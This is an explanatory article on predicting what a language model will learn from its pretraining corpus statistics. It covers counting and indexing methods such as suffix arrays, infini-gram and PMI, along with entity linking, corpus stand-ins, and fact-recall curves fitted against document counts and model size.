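# Predicting what a language model will learn from the statistics of its pretraining data

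## How training text becomes behavior, and what counts as a forecast

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A training procedure derives its rules from a pretraining corpus, a body of text that now often runs to trillions of words. The developer has this corpus before training starts and can measure properties such as how often a name occurs, how often two names appear in the same document, and what share of the text concerns chemistry or law. Researchers study how much they can predict about the finished model from these measurements, called corpus statistics. A developer who could tell in advance that a mix of text would produce a biased model, or one with dangerous knowledge, could change the mix instead of repairing the model afterwards.

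### From text to a trained model

Software first cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model itself is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that does come next in the corpus and charges a penalty, the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Over a passage the loss is the average

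loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(next token | all tokens before it),

where T is the number of predictions. After each batch of text the procedure shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then takes the next batch. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, and each copy is a checkpoint.

Models learn facts and manners from this procedure only because they help with prediction. If "Paris" follows "The capital of France is" in 90% of the places where the phrase occurs, the loss on the next word is lowest when the model gives "Paris" a probability of 90%. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes how training distributes probability in line with the corpus, which leaves a measurable trace of the corpus's word frequencies in the model's test results. This is the basic reason to expect counts to forecast a model's behavior. Counts are not sufficient,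 however, because a model must also assign probabilities to sentences that appear nowhere in its corpus, and a count of existing sentences does not show how it will generalize to new ones.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text in the style of its sources but does not yet act as an assistant. Midtraining is a shorter run on selected text, often mathematics, code and questions with answers. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant using example conversations, comparisons between better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of midtraining (including a stage on long documents)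 and 45 billion of post-training. Post-training accounts for under 1% of the total, but that share is a poor measure of its influence because post-training comes last and directly targets the model's behavior.

The stages also overlap in content. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report adding instructions and worked reasoning to the midtraining data to prepare for post-training. Strictly, a forecast from the pretraining corpus applies only to the base model, and extending it to the assistant requires an assumption about what the later stages leave unchanged.

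### Why most things are rare

Some words and names appear far more often in a corpus than others. Under Zipf's law, an item's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, and the tenth about a tenth as often. This is partly because a few words are useful in nearly every sentence, and because writers keep returning to people and places that readers already know, which makes them better known still. Scholars have proposed several fuller explanations but haven't agreed on one.

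Suppose a corpus holds one billion mentions of 100,000 different people, and the counts follow Zipf's law exactly. The most mentioned person gets about 83 million mentions, the thousandth about 83,000 and the last about 830. The top hundred people get 43% of all mentions, while the bottom 50,000, who are in the "long tail" of rarely mentioned people, get less than 6% combined.

Real corpora look much like this. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg in the corpus used to train OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model. An obscure village or a rare chemical compound may have only a handful. Most of the distinct things one could ask a model about are also rarely mentioned, which leaves little text for the model to learn from and few mentions for a forecaster to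 count.

### Facts, skills, biases and dispositions

The behaviors worth forecasting fall into four kinds. A fact is a piece of information, such as the area of Brazil. A skill is a procedure that works on cases that are not in the corpus, such as comparing any two numbers. A bias is a systematic tendency to favor some answer or group without a reason in the task. A disposition is a pattern of behavior across many situations, such as flattering the user, refusing a request, or guessing when unsure.

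One short question can involve facts, a skill, a bias and a disposition. To work out whether France or Brazil is larger, a model needs two facts, the size of each country, and the skill of comparing them. It may instead follow a bias and name the country mentioned more often in its training text, which is France, with 211.5 million mentions to Brazil's 67.3 million. If it has no good grounds for an answer, whether it admits that depends on its disposition.

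The biased rule often gives the right answer because larger countries tend to be mentioned more (Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of area and of mentions). To study how the rule develops, Chan and colleagues trained small models of 163 million weights on natural text mixed with a little synthetic text stating correct comparisons. Early in training, mention counts best explained the models' choices. Later, the order of the two names in the question explained them best, and the true answer became the best predictor only if the mix contained enough synthetic comparisons. When the researchers evened out the number of mentions per country, the models relied less on frequency early in training and learned the correct method sooner. The uneven distribution of mentions was therefore a cause of the bias, which gives some reason to hope that counts can help forecast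 what a model will learn.

Facts and skills are capabilities. Biases and dispositions are propensities. In the informal definition of *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), a capability is what a system can do and a propensity is what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn the difference into mathematics. Write σ for the S-shaped logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The usual model of a capability θ facing a task of difficulty b is

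P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where a sets how sharp the transition is. More capability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b_low)) · σ(a(b_high − θ)),

so that success is likely only inside a band, and both too little and too much of the tendency do harm. Their example is a system that likes red and must pick the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight fondness for red is enough to cause a mistake. If the blue pot holds $200, the same fondness does no damage. Across six families of models, propensities that the researchers estimated on one set of tasks predicted behavior on other tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted better than either alone.

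A forecaster can usefully predict that a model will have more of a capability, but a good forecast about a propensity has to specify how much and in what situation. The same text may also affect capabilities and propensities differently. For example, a history of fraud can teach a model how fraud works without making it more inclined to commit fraud. Regulators have also begun to separate the two. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice requires AI developers to examine propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, as a source of risk beyond capabilities.

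### What makes a prediction a forecast

A prediction from the corpus counts as a forecast only if the forecaster makes it before the model trains and it names a measurable outcome, such as accuracy on a fixed list of questions. It must also do better than a simple baseline and hold on cases that the forecaster did not use to build the method.

The third demand is easy to underrate. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, assembled 682 real training runs, showed each forecaster the first 20% of a run with its settings and code, and asked for a prediction of the rest. Their skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's error to the error of repeating the last observed value. A score of one is perfect, zero is no better than repetition, and a negative score is worse. On smooth loss curves the best language model scored 0.66, but a curve-fitting program with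 no information about the experiment scored 0.62, so the model's score is weak evidence of insight into training. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning the gap was much larger, 0.43 against 0.13.

The researchers also fixed their main test sets before evaluating any forecaster, and kept runs that branch off one another on the same side of the split, since the results of one branch partly reveal those of the other. Their forecasters start a fifth of the way into training, so these are not forecasts from a corpus, but forecasts from a corpus can be scored the same way. For instance, a forecast about facts should have to beat the previous model's score on the same questions, or a simple count of how often each name occurs.

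The nearest thing to a forecast from first principles concerns the loss itself. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from two measurable properties of text. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−β). The uncertainty about the next token shrinks toward a floor as the model sees more preceding tokens, as n^(−γ). A corpus of P tokens measures any link with a sampling error of about P^(−1/2), and links weaker than that disappear in the noise. Setting n^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) gives the longest useful context, which grows as P^(1/(2β)). Putting that length into the second relation gives the result:

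loss above the floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of machine-written short stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the exponent should be about 0.185, and ten times as much text should cut the excess loss by about 35%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. The loss curves of models trained from scratch on increasingly large subsets of each corpus closely matched the predicted slopes, and the formula has no free parameter to fit to those curves.

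The result is impressive but has two gaps. First, counting long contexts directly is infeasible, so Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ from models already trained on the text. Second, loss is an average over every token, so two models with the same loss can give completely different answers about Luxembourg.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) comes closer to behavior, using corpus statistics to predict when models acquire facts that were not used to fit the method. The models had already finished training, so this is what weather scientists call a hindcast, a prediction of a past event from information available before it. A hindcast is good evidence if the analyst fixes the method before looking at the outcome.

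Most studies report something weaker, a correlation found after training. Researchers take a finished model, count how often terms appear in its corpus, and show that the model does better on frequent ones. An analyst who tries many statistics will find one that fits. Text about famous things may also differ in other ways that explain the result, such as clearer explanations or more varied phrasing. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these observational studies with interventions, in which researchers edit the documents, train again and compare the results. A correlation that isn't causal can still forecast well if the next corpus resembles the last one. It fails when a developer edits the corpus to change the model, which is the use that matters most for safety.

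### What the evidence costs

Counting takes the least compute of any way to gather evidence, given a rule for which documents are relevant. Nadkarni and colleagues note that with billions of documents, only the simplest methods, such as searching for terms, remain feasible. Labeling with a classifier takes more compute, because a small model has to process each document, or a sample, to mark its topic, quality or tone. Any mistakes in the labels carry over into the forecast. Running an existing language model over the text and recording its internal features, or patterns of activity, takes still more. These features can capture regularities that a word list would miss, provided that the existing model resembles the one the developer plans to train.

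Beyond this point, the forecaster has to train a model. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, presents five small models built for such research. Pretraining the smallest, which has 275 million weights, takes about 190 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, or about a day on eight GPUs. The largest, which has 2.7 billion weights, takes about 21,500 GPU-hours, or about a week on 128 GPUs. A trend line through the four smaller models predicted the largest model's average benchmark score of 56.5 to within 0.3 points. Trial runs can also preview how learning unfolds. The phases that Chan and colleagues saw in their small models appeared in the same order in OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion weights, though a phase was missing for some tasks and model sizes.

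The most direct way to measure how a set of documents affects a model is to train the model with and without them, which takes at least two full runs. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that one run of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 takes about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs and costs $2.75 million. Researchers therefore look for cheaper methods. Nadkarni and colleagues restart from a checkpoint and repeat only part of the training on edited text. Others use influence functions to estimate the effect of removing documents without any retraining.

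### Why the research depends on open corpora

All of these methods require access to the training text. The standard subject has long been Pythia, a suite of 16 models released by the research group EleutherAI in 2023. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recounts that every model in the suite was trained on the same data in the same order, and that both the checkpoints and the 825-gibibyte corpus, the Pile, are public. The newer OLMo models are also released with their data, code and checkpoints. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports that the team used this access to trace social reasoning back to the training text, and found that writing rich in dialogue had an outsized influence.

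Predicting what a model will learn from its pretraining data requires knowing what is in that data, and open weights don't provide this. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) points out that the developers of LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek, all open-weight models, disclose little about the composition of their pretraining data. This has already made some results hard to interpret. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments on open-weight models in which reinforcement learning worked as well with spurious rewards as with correct ones. That would make sense if the midtraining data already contained the test questions, but outsiders could not check the data directly.

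Even the behavior of a closed model, which people can use only through a company's service, is hard to determine. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists the obstacles. The company may change the model without changing its name. On one test of recognizing prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between March and June 2023. Hidden instructions, filters and search tools may produce behavior that an outsider would attribute to the model. The service also rarely reveals the probabilities behind its text, so a researcher cannot see how close the model came to giving another answer.

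Relying on open models has its own drawback, because they are weaker than the models most people use. The largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and accepts only 2,048 tokens of input. Newer open models do far better but still trail the strongest commercial systems. Commercial developers could run the same forecasts on their own corpora, but nobody outside their companies could check the results.

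## Counting how often a corpus supports a behavior

The simplest way to predict whether a model will learn a behavior is to count the training documents that could teach it. Computers can easily count exact strings of text, but a fact or an attitude can be worded in many ways. Forecasters therefore have to choose a pattern to count in place of the behavior, then measure how often the pattern matches irrelevant documents or misses relevant ones.

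### The steps of a count

The pattern, or signature, depends on the behavior. For a fact it is usually a pair of names, since a document that mentions both Dante and Florence may well say that Florence was Dante's birthplace. For a skill it may be a format, such as worked subtraction problems. A disposition such as flattery has no fixed vocabulary, so its signature has to rely on a judgment about tone.

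The next step is to collect aliases. Chan and colleagues added up the mentions of "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S." to get one count for the country. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact whenever its two entities appear in the same sentence, and accepts "Boeing" as a mention of Boeing Commercial Airplanes. Reducing words to their dictionary forms greatly improved its matching.

After searching the corpus for all these names, the forecaster has to deal with duplicates. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) looked for duplicates in ten corpora by computing a short fingerprint of every document and finding repeats. About half the documents in RedPajama, an open corpus of roughly a trillion tokens, were duplicates. A count of exposures should include duplicates, because a model that trains on five copies of a page sees it five times, and the builders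 of the Pile repeated some sources on purpose. Duplicates should be removed only when counting independent sources. Fingerprints also miss near-copies. C4, a web corpus with no exact duplicates, still contains batches of pages that differ only in a phone number.

A few documents can also distort a count by repeating one word many times. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) advises against relying on raw counts for this reason, and caps extreme counts within each document. A cruder remedy is to count the documents that contain the word.

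Finally, someone has to read a random sample of the matches to estimate the search's precision, which is the share of matches that are relevant. Elazar and colleagues read 100 matches for each kind of personal information in each corpus. All the email address matches they read in RedPajama were correct, but only 43% were in the Pile, so precision measured in one corpus may not hold in another.

Misses are harder to estimate, because the forecaster needs a set of relevant documents that came from some other method. The share of those that the search finds is its recall. Together the two figures correct the count:

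relevant documents ≈ matches × precision ÷ recall.

If a search returns 10,000 documents with 60% precision and 80% recall, the corpus holds about 7,500 relevant ones.

### The standard early case

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) built the counting pipeline that many later studies follow or try to improve. They wanted to count the documents that support the answer to each question in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two large sets of factual questions. They relied mainly on entity linking, in which software matches a name to the person, place or thing it refers to and attaches that entity's database identifier. Running the linker, DBpedia Spotlight, over 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

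For every entity, the pipeline stored a list of the documents that mention it. To measure support for "In what city was the poet Dante born?", it counted the documents on both Dante's list and Florence's. Many questions mention several entities, and for these the pipeline used the one that shared the most documents with the answer. If no document mentioned both that entity and the answer, the researchers dropped the question, since the most likely cause was a linking error.

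They then drew 300 TriviaQA questions and read one matched document for each. The document contained enough to answer the question in 33% of cases, something relevant but insufficient in 27%, and nothing useful in the other 40%. Precision is 33% if only sufficient documents count, or 60% if all relevant ones do, with a sampling error of five or six percentage points either way.

The useless matches may not matter much. If 40% of the matches were useless for every question, all the counts would be too high by the same factor and their ranking would be unchanged. But very common names often appear in the same document by accident, so the useless share may be higher for famous names, which could distort the ranking. A single average over 300 questions can't rule this out.

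Counting how often the question and answer entities appear together seems to be worth the effort. Model accuracy also rose with counts of either entity alone. But among questions whose two entities shared fewer than five documents, the single-entity counts no longer correlated with accuracy. They had apparently predicted accuracy only because famous entities co-occur more often with other entities in general.

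*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) also drops entities with a count of zero, because a zero may mean either that the linker failed or that the corpus lacks the entity, and because zero has no logarithm. But this discards some of the rarest facts, for which predicting that the model won't know them would be most useful.

### Four ways to find a match

Exact string search is fast and makes it easy to see why a document matched, but it misses trivial variants. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) searched 1.4 trillion tokens of educational web pages for "olympics gold medalist" and found 838 exact matches, while the more usual "olympic gold medalist" had 95,816. Their tool finds such variants by comparing words as vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words of similar meaning. When they used it to look for leaked test questions,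 it flagged 36 that exact search had missed, and a manual check confirmed 29 of them. Because the tool compares text word by word, it cannot match "U.S." with "United States".

A document can also contain an exact match for a string but be about something else. Ai2's OlmoTrace tool links a model's output to training documents that contain the same words. In *InfiniSearch*, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) tried it on an answer about vicarious trauma, the distress of people who work with trauma victims. One of the top matches for a list of symptoms came from a text about nicotine and caffeine.

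Entity linking deals with ambiguous names. In an article about an American football player, "Buffalo" may be the team in one sentence and the city in the next. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labeled the entities in all of English Wikipedia using its hyperlinks, a newer entity linker, and software that identifies what phrases like "the team" refer to. It then compared ways of searching for 1,000 entities, using a language model to judge the matches. Precision stayed above 97% for searches that used these labels, however many passages were retrieved. It fell to 84% for exact search on the entity's main name, and to 27% for a search that ignored capitals and included aliases. Aliases can do more harm than good in a string search. For example, one of Buffalo's aliases is "City of Light", which is better known as a name for Paris.

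Labeling the 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight GPUs. At the same rate, a trillion tokens would take about 11,000 GPU-days. For large corpora, researchers tend to use a linker that needs less compute or label only a sample. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization*, for example, ran DBpedia Spotlight on a random tenth of the documents in OLMo 2's main training mix.

Text retrieval ranks documents by how well they fit a query, as a web search engine does, and can find passages that use none of the query's words. InfiniSearch uses a language model to generate related terms, such as "compassion fatigue" for vicarious trauma, and also searches for those. In a test of 301 queries whose relevant documents were known, searching for the main terms alone found 70% of those documents, and adding the related terms raised this to 85%. For the hardest tenth of the queries, the share rose from 16%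 to 45%. But the expanded search matched 3.8 million documents per query, while on average only 228 were relevant. Other models then have to pick out the best few, which produces a short list of documents but not a count of all the relevant ones. For a forecaster, retrieval is most useful for estimating what a stricter search missed.

Classifiers are useful for detecting signatures that have no characteristic words, such as a hostile tone, but their results depend heavily on how the developer defined the category. When Elazar and colleagues measured toxic language in their corpora, the lowest rate for any corpus was 1% using a classifier and 0.01% using a word list.

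### How to search trillions of tokens

Reading an entire corpus for every query would be far too slow, so all these tools rely on an index built once and reused. The most familiar kind lists the documents that contain each word, like the index of a book. Elazar and colleagues used one to search for words and combinations of words. For statistics that require reading all the text, such as document lengths, they split the corpus among many processors and added up the results. They could analyze more than 35 terabytes on one large machine.

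For phrases of any length, the usual structure is a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Take the word "banana". The text starting at each of its six letters, in alphabetical order, is

a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana.

To count "an", the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it. They are "ana" and "anana", which are next to each other, so the count is two. In a longer text there may be millions of entries between the first and the last, but the program doesn't need to read them, because subtracting the first position from the last and adding one gives the count. Each comparison halves the part of the list that remains, so finding each end takes about 40 comparisons in a list of 1.4 trillion entries.

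*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to four open corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. The index takes seven bytes per token and can stay on disk. On the 1.4 trillion tokens of RedPajama, counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, regardless of how long or common the phrase is. The engine can also count co-occurrences, using queries such as "(vicarious OR Vicarious) AND trauma".

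Newer versions of infini-gram are smaller or faster. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, compress the text and index together to 44% of the size of the original text. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single machine, but queries are slower, with short phrases taking up to 0.4 seconds. Yoneda and colleagues favor speed over size. Their index for 1.4 trillion tokens takes up 21.6 terabytes, but 95% of exact searches finish within 0.34 milliseconds, compared with 11 milliseconds for infini-gram on the same text. When searching for similar phrases, 95% of searches finish within 0.28 seconds.

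Building the index used to be the slow part. Liu and colleagues took about two days to index RedPajama, and every new corpus needs a new index. *Cascade* (Khan and Pandey, 2026) uses a graphics processor to index the 238 billion tokens of the Pile in 37 minutes on one server, which is fast enough for a developer to recount after each change to the data mix.

Faster searching does not improve the matches. Ruckdeschel and colleagues, who used an infini-gram index of the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2, note that the search can miss a word simply because it is misspelled or has a stray quotation mark before it.

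### Co-occurrence beyond chance

Two common names will share many documents even if they have nothing to do with each other. One way to allow for this is to use a co-occurrence rate, the share of documents mentioning A that also mention B. Another is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the number of shared documents with the number to expect by chance:

PMI(A, B) = log₂ [ P(A and B) / (P(A) · P(B)) ],

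where each P is the share of all documents that contain the name or names.

Suppose that of 1,000,000 documents, 1,000 mention A, 2,000 mention B and 50 mention both. The co-occurrence rate is 5% of A's documents and 2.5% of B's. If the names were unrelated, B would appear in 0.2% of A's documents, the same rate as in the whole corpus, and 2 documents would mention both. The actual count is 25 times as high, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits. A PMI of zero means the names appear together as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means they appear together less often.

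PMI is unreliable for rare names. If A and B each appear in only one document, and it is the same document, the ratio is a million and the PMI is 19.9 bits. The usual precaution is to ignore pairs below some minimum count. PMI also measures how strongly two names are associated, not how much text about them a model is trained on. A pair with 50 shared documents can have the same PMI as a pair with 50,000, so a forecaster needs the raw count as well.

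It is hard to know in advance which statistic will predict best. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) compares several for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. It measures how well a simple linear formula can reproduce the model's answers for a given relation, such as country to capital. The rank correlation with that outcome was 0.46 for the joint count, 0.55 for the co-occurrence rate pooled over each relation's pairs, and 0.57 for the count of the answer alone. Any claim for a more sophisticated measure should therefore include the single-name counts for comparison.

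The model's probabilities for common words need a similar correction. A model may give "man" a higher probability than "woman" partly because "man" is the more frequent word in general. *SPAGBias* (Su, Lou and colleagues, 2026) normalizes the model's probabilities for word frequency before comparing them. Without that step, a forecaster could mistake a word's overall frequency for an association with the topic.

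### Counting up to a checkpoint

A total for the whole corpus shows how often a model will have seen something by the end of training. Forecasting when the model will learn it requires the count up to each checkpoint, which depends on the order of the training data. For *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that goes through the training batches in order and records every appearance of about 10,000 terms. The program took about a day to go through two trillion tokens on 900 processors.

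The program counts a co-occurrence only if both terms fall in the same training sequence, the stretch of text that the model processes at once. This is more accurate than counting by document, because training often splits long documents into several sequences, and the model never processes the two ends together. By the end of training, the sequence counts were only about 6% lower than the document counts from *What's In My Big Data?*, so whole-document counts are a fair substitute when the training batches are unavailable.

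Chan and colleagues adapted this program to compare two entities at each training step t, using

log [ count_t(A) / count_t(B) ].

The logarithm of the ratio is the same for 10 mentions against 5 as for 10 million against 5 million, which makes early and late checkpoints comparable. LMEnt's index also records the training step at which each passage appeared, so researchers can compare a model just before and just after training on a fact.

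### When one corpus can stand in for another

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders often have to count in a different corpus and hope that it is similar. Kandpal and colleagues provide the best evidence that this can work. They counted the documents relevant to each TriviaQA question in the Pile, C4, OpenWebText, Wikipedia and the English part of ROOTS, the corpus behind the BLOOM models. The rank correlations between pairs of corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. The lowest all involved Wikipedia, and every pair among the other four corpora had a correlation of at least 0.94.

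This agreement is reassuring for questions of general knowledge. The corpora come largely from the same English-language web, and topics that are famous in one part of it tend to be famous in the rest. But a rank correlation shows only that the questions fall in a similar order, not that their counts are similar in size. Kandpal and colleagues had to assume more when they estimated counts for GPT-3, whose training data is secret. They took counts from OpenWebText, which was collected in a similar way, and scaled them up to the size of GPT-3's corpus. Because the estimates were uncertain, they put the results in an appendix.

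A public corpus is least reliable as a stand-in for a model's training data when the text being counted is text the developer deliberately added or removed. If a company filters out instructions for making weapons, a public web corpus will overstate how much of this safety-relevant material its model saw. Public corpora are also unreliable for estimating exposure to private documents, machine-written training text and languages they barely cover.

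Substitutes that are not text corpora can be much worse. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compares entity counts in Wikidata, a public database of facts, with those in Dolma, the corpus of the first OLMo models. The correlation between the logarithms of the two counts was only 0.29. *All Entities are Not Created Equal* (2024) uses the number of Google search hits instead. Limiting the search to 2018 or to 2024 changed the frequency band of fewer than 2% of entities, so hit counts are stable over time, but they may still match a particular corpus poorly.

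If a model's weights are public, they can be used to infer something about its pretraining data. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to estimate how often a term occurred in pretraining from how neatly a language model represents relations that involve the term. The estimates are approximate, but the statistical model also worked on a second language model with a different corpus. The method requires a finished language model, so it can't forecast that model's behavior before training, but it could help forecast the behavior of a successor trained on similar data.

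## Forecasting which facts a model will recall

Facts are probably the easiest behavior to forecast, because each has a definite answer and a pair of names to count. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for each TriviaQA question. They then showed models four solved examples, asked the question, and accepted only an exact match with a listed answer. BLOOM-176B, which has 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 relevant documents in its corpus and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. Smaller BLOOM models and the GPT-Neo family showed the same trend, on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

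### Are rare facts simply harder?

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models fail on questions with few relevant pretraining documents because those questions are harder, rather than because the documents are few. Five annotators had answered some of the Natural Questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the researchers could grade each annotator against the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models were least accurate.

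The people in this comparison could read the answer, while the models had to remember it. When the researchers removed this difference by giving GPT-Neo models the right paragraph, the models' accuracy also fell as the number of relevant documents rose. Questions about rare things seem to be slightly easier than average for anyone who has the text, perhaps because they tend to ask for simple details. So the difficulty of these questions does not explain why models fail to recall the answers.

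The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice on the C4 corpus. Before the second run, they took 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of relevant-document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and deleted every document relevant to those questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions with few, so the deletion made little difference there.

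This is good evidence that the documents cause the recall, at least for common facts. But the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, and the researchers compared the two models only on questions whose documents they had deleted. Comparing them on similar questions whose documents were kept would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training.

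### From a count to a probability

To turn counts into a forecast, one can draw a logistic curve through known results. With n relevant documents,

P(correct) = σ(c + k · log₁₀ n).

The logistic function σ equals 0.25 at −1.10 and 0.55 at 0.20. The two BLOOM results are three tenfold steps apart, so k = (0.20 + 1.10)/3 = 0.43, and c = −1.10 − 0.43 = −1.53. The curve then predicts an accuracy of about 34% at 100 documents and 44% at 1,000. Averaging the predicted probabilities over all the questions in a test forecasts the model's score. We can also use the curve to roughly estimate the effect of extra data. Doubling the documents for a fact from 100 to 200 raises the chance of recall from 34% to about 37%.

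A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit any two points perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the curve has the right shape. A straight line through the same points predicts 35% and 45%, nearly the same as the logistic curve. But the two shapes diverge outside the measured range. For a fact to reach 90% accuracy, the line predicts it would need about 30 million relevant documents, while the logistic curve predicts 400 million.

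The fit makes other assumptions. It treats averages over wide ranges of counts as measurements at exactly 10 and 10,000 documents. It lets accuracy fall to zero and rise to 100%, although lucky guesses keep it above zero and badly written questions keep it below 100%. It also assumes that the share of useless matches is the same for rare and famous names, and that the next model will have the same size and a similar training recipe. Even if all these assumptions hold, the fit only predicts what share of facts with similar counts the model will know, not whether it will know any particular one.

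### Model size and the rarest facts

Larger models recall more from the same text. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size (R² = 0.98). Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) weights to match people, or a strong system trained for question answering, although they give the figure as one quadrillion (10¹⁵) in their introduction. Even a quadrillion is over 5,000 times the size of BLOOM-176B.

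Models from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this was too pessimistic. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on about 1,300 facts in seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 67% of the sixth-tier questions, all of which Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion weights, had got wrong when Li sorted them into tiers. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 knows as much as an open model with about 4.7 trillion weights, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15 trillion, which is far short of a quadrillion. On the seventh tier, the best models still reached only 22–28%, partly by guessing. Li's questions differ from Kandpal and colleagues', so this doesn't test their figure directly, but models clearly learned many rare facts much sooner than the line implied.

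The shape of the curve may explain the error. Li describes accuracy on each tier as an S-curve in the logarithm of model size. The curve is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Among open-weight models, a tenfold increase in weights raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points on the fourth tier but only 2 on the seventh. A straight line fitted to the flat early part of such a curve will greatly overstate the size needed for high accuracy. Better training methods seem to have contributed little. At a fixed size, open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 improved by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

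Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored every reference from 0 to 1 for whether it was real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models of known size, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of weights in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. Since 0.46/1.48 is about 0.31, and 10^0.31 is about 2, ten times as much literature on a topic helps about as much as doubling the size of the model. The coefficient of 0.46 is also close to the 0.43 in the BLOOM curve above, though this may be a coincidence, because the models, the tasks and the counts all differ.

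The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality, compared with 42% for model size alone. It rests on correlations, and S only stands in for the number of times each topic appears in the training data, which Smith and colleagues could not examine. Still, models do much better on common topics than on rare ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 on climate change, the subject of about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, the subject of 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to score 0.90 on the rarer topic, though their published coefficients give closer to 33 trillion.

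A forecast of recall must also specify how the model will be questioned. When DeepSeek V4 Pro could reason before answering, its score on Li's sixth tier rose from 16.5% to 46.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 12 points lower overall than Opus 4.6, which Li attributes mainly to more frequent refusals. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, point out that common methods of generating text discard improbable words, and that the correct name in a rare fact is often one of them. Counts are therefore a better guide to what a base model has stored than to what an assistant will answer. Counts matter even less if the assistant can search. Kandpal and colleagues found that adding three retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs to the question raised GPT-Neo's accuracy for facts of every frequency, especially rare ones.

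### What a count leaves out

In the models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer tracked recall better than the count of either name or the subject's page views. But a model could still forget frequent facts. When the researchers tested their one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps, they found that it both gained and lost more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones. They report that it forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times and learned 8% of those that appeared ten times or fewer.

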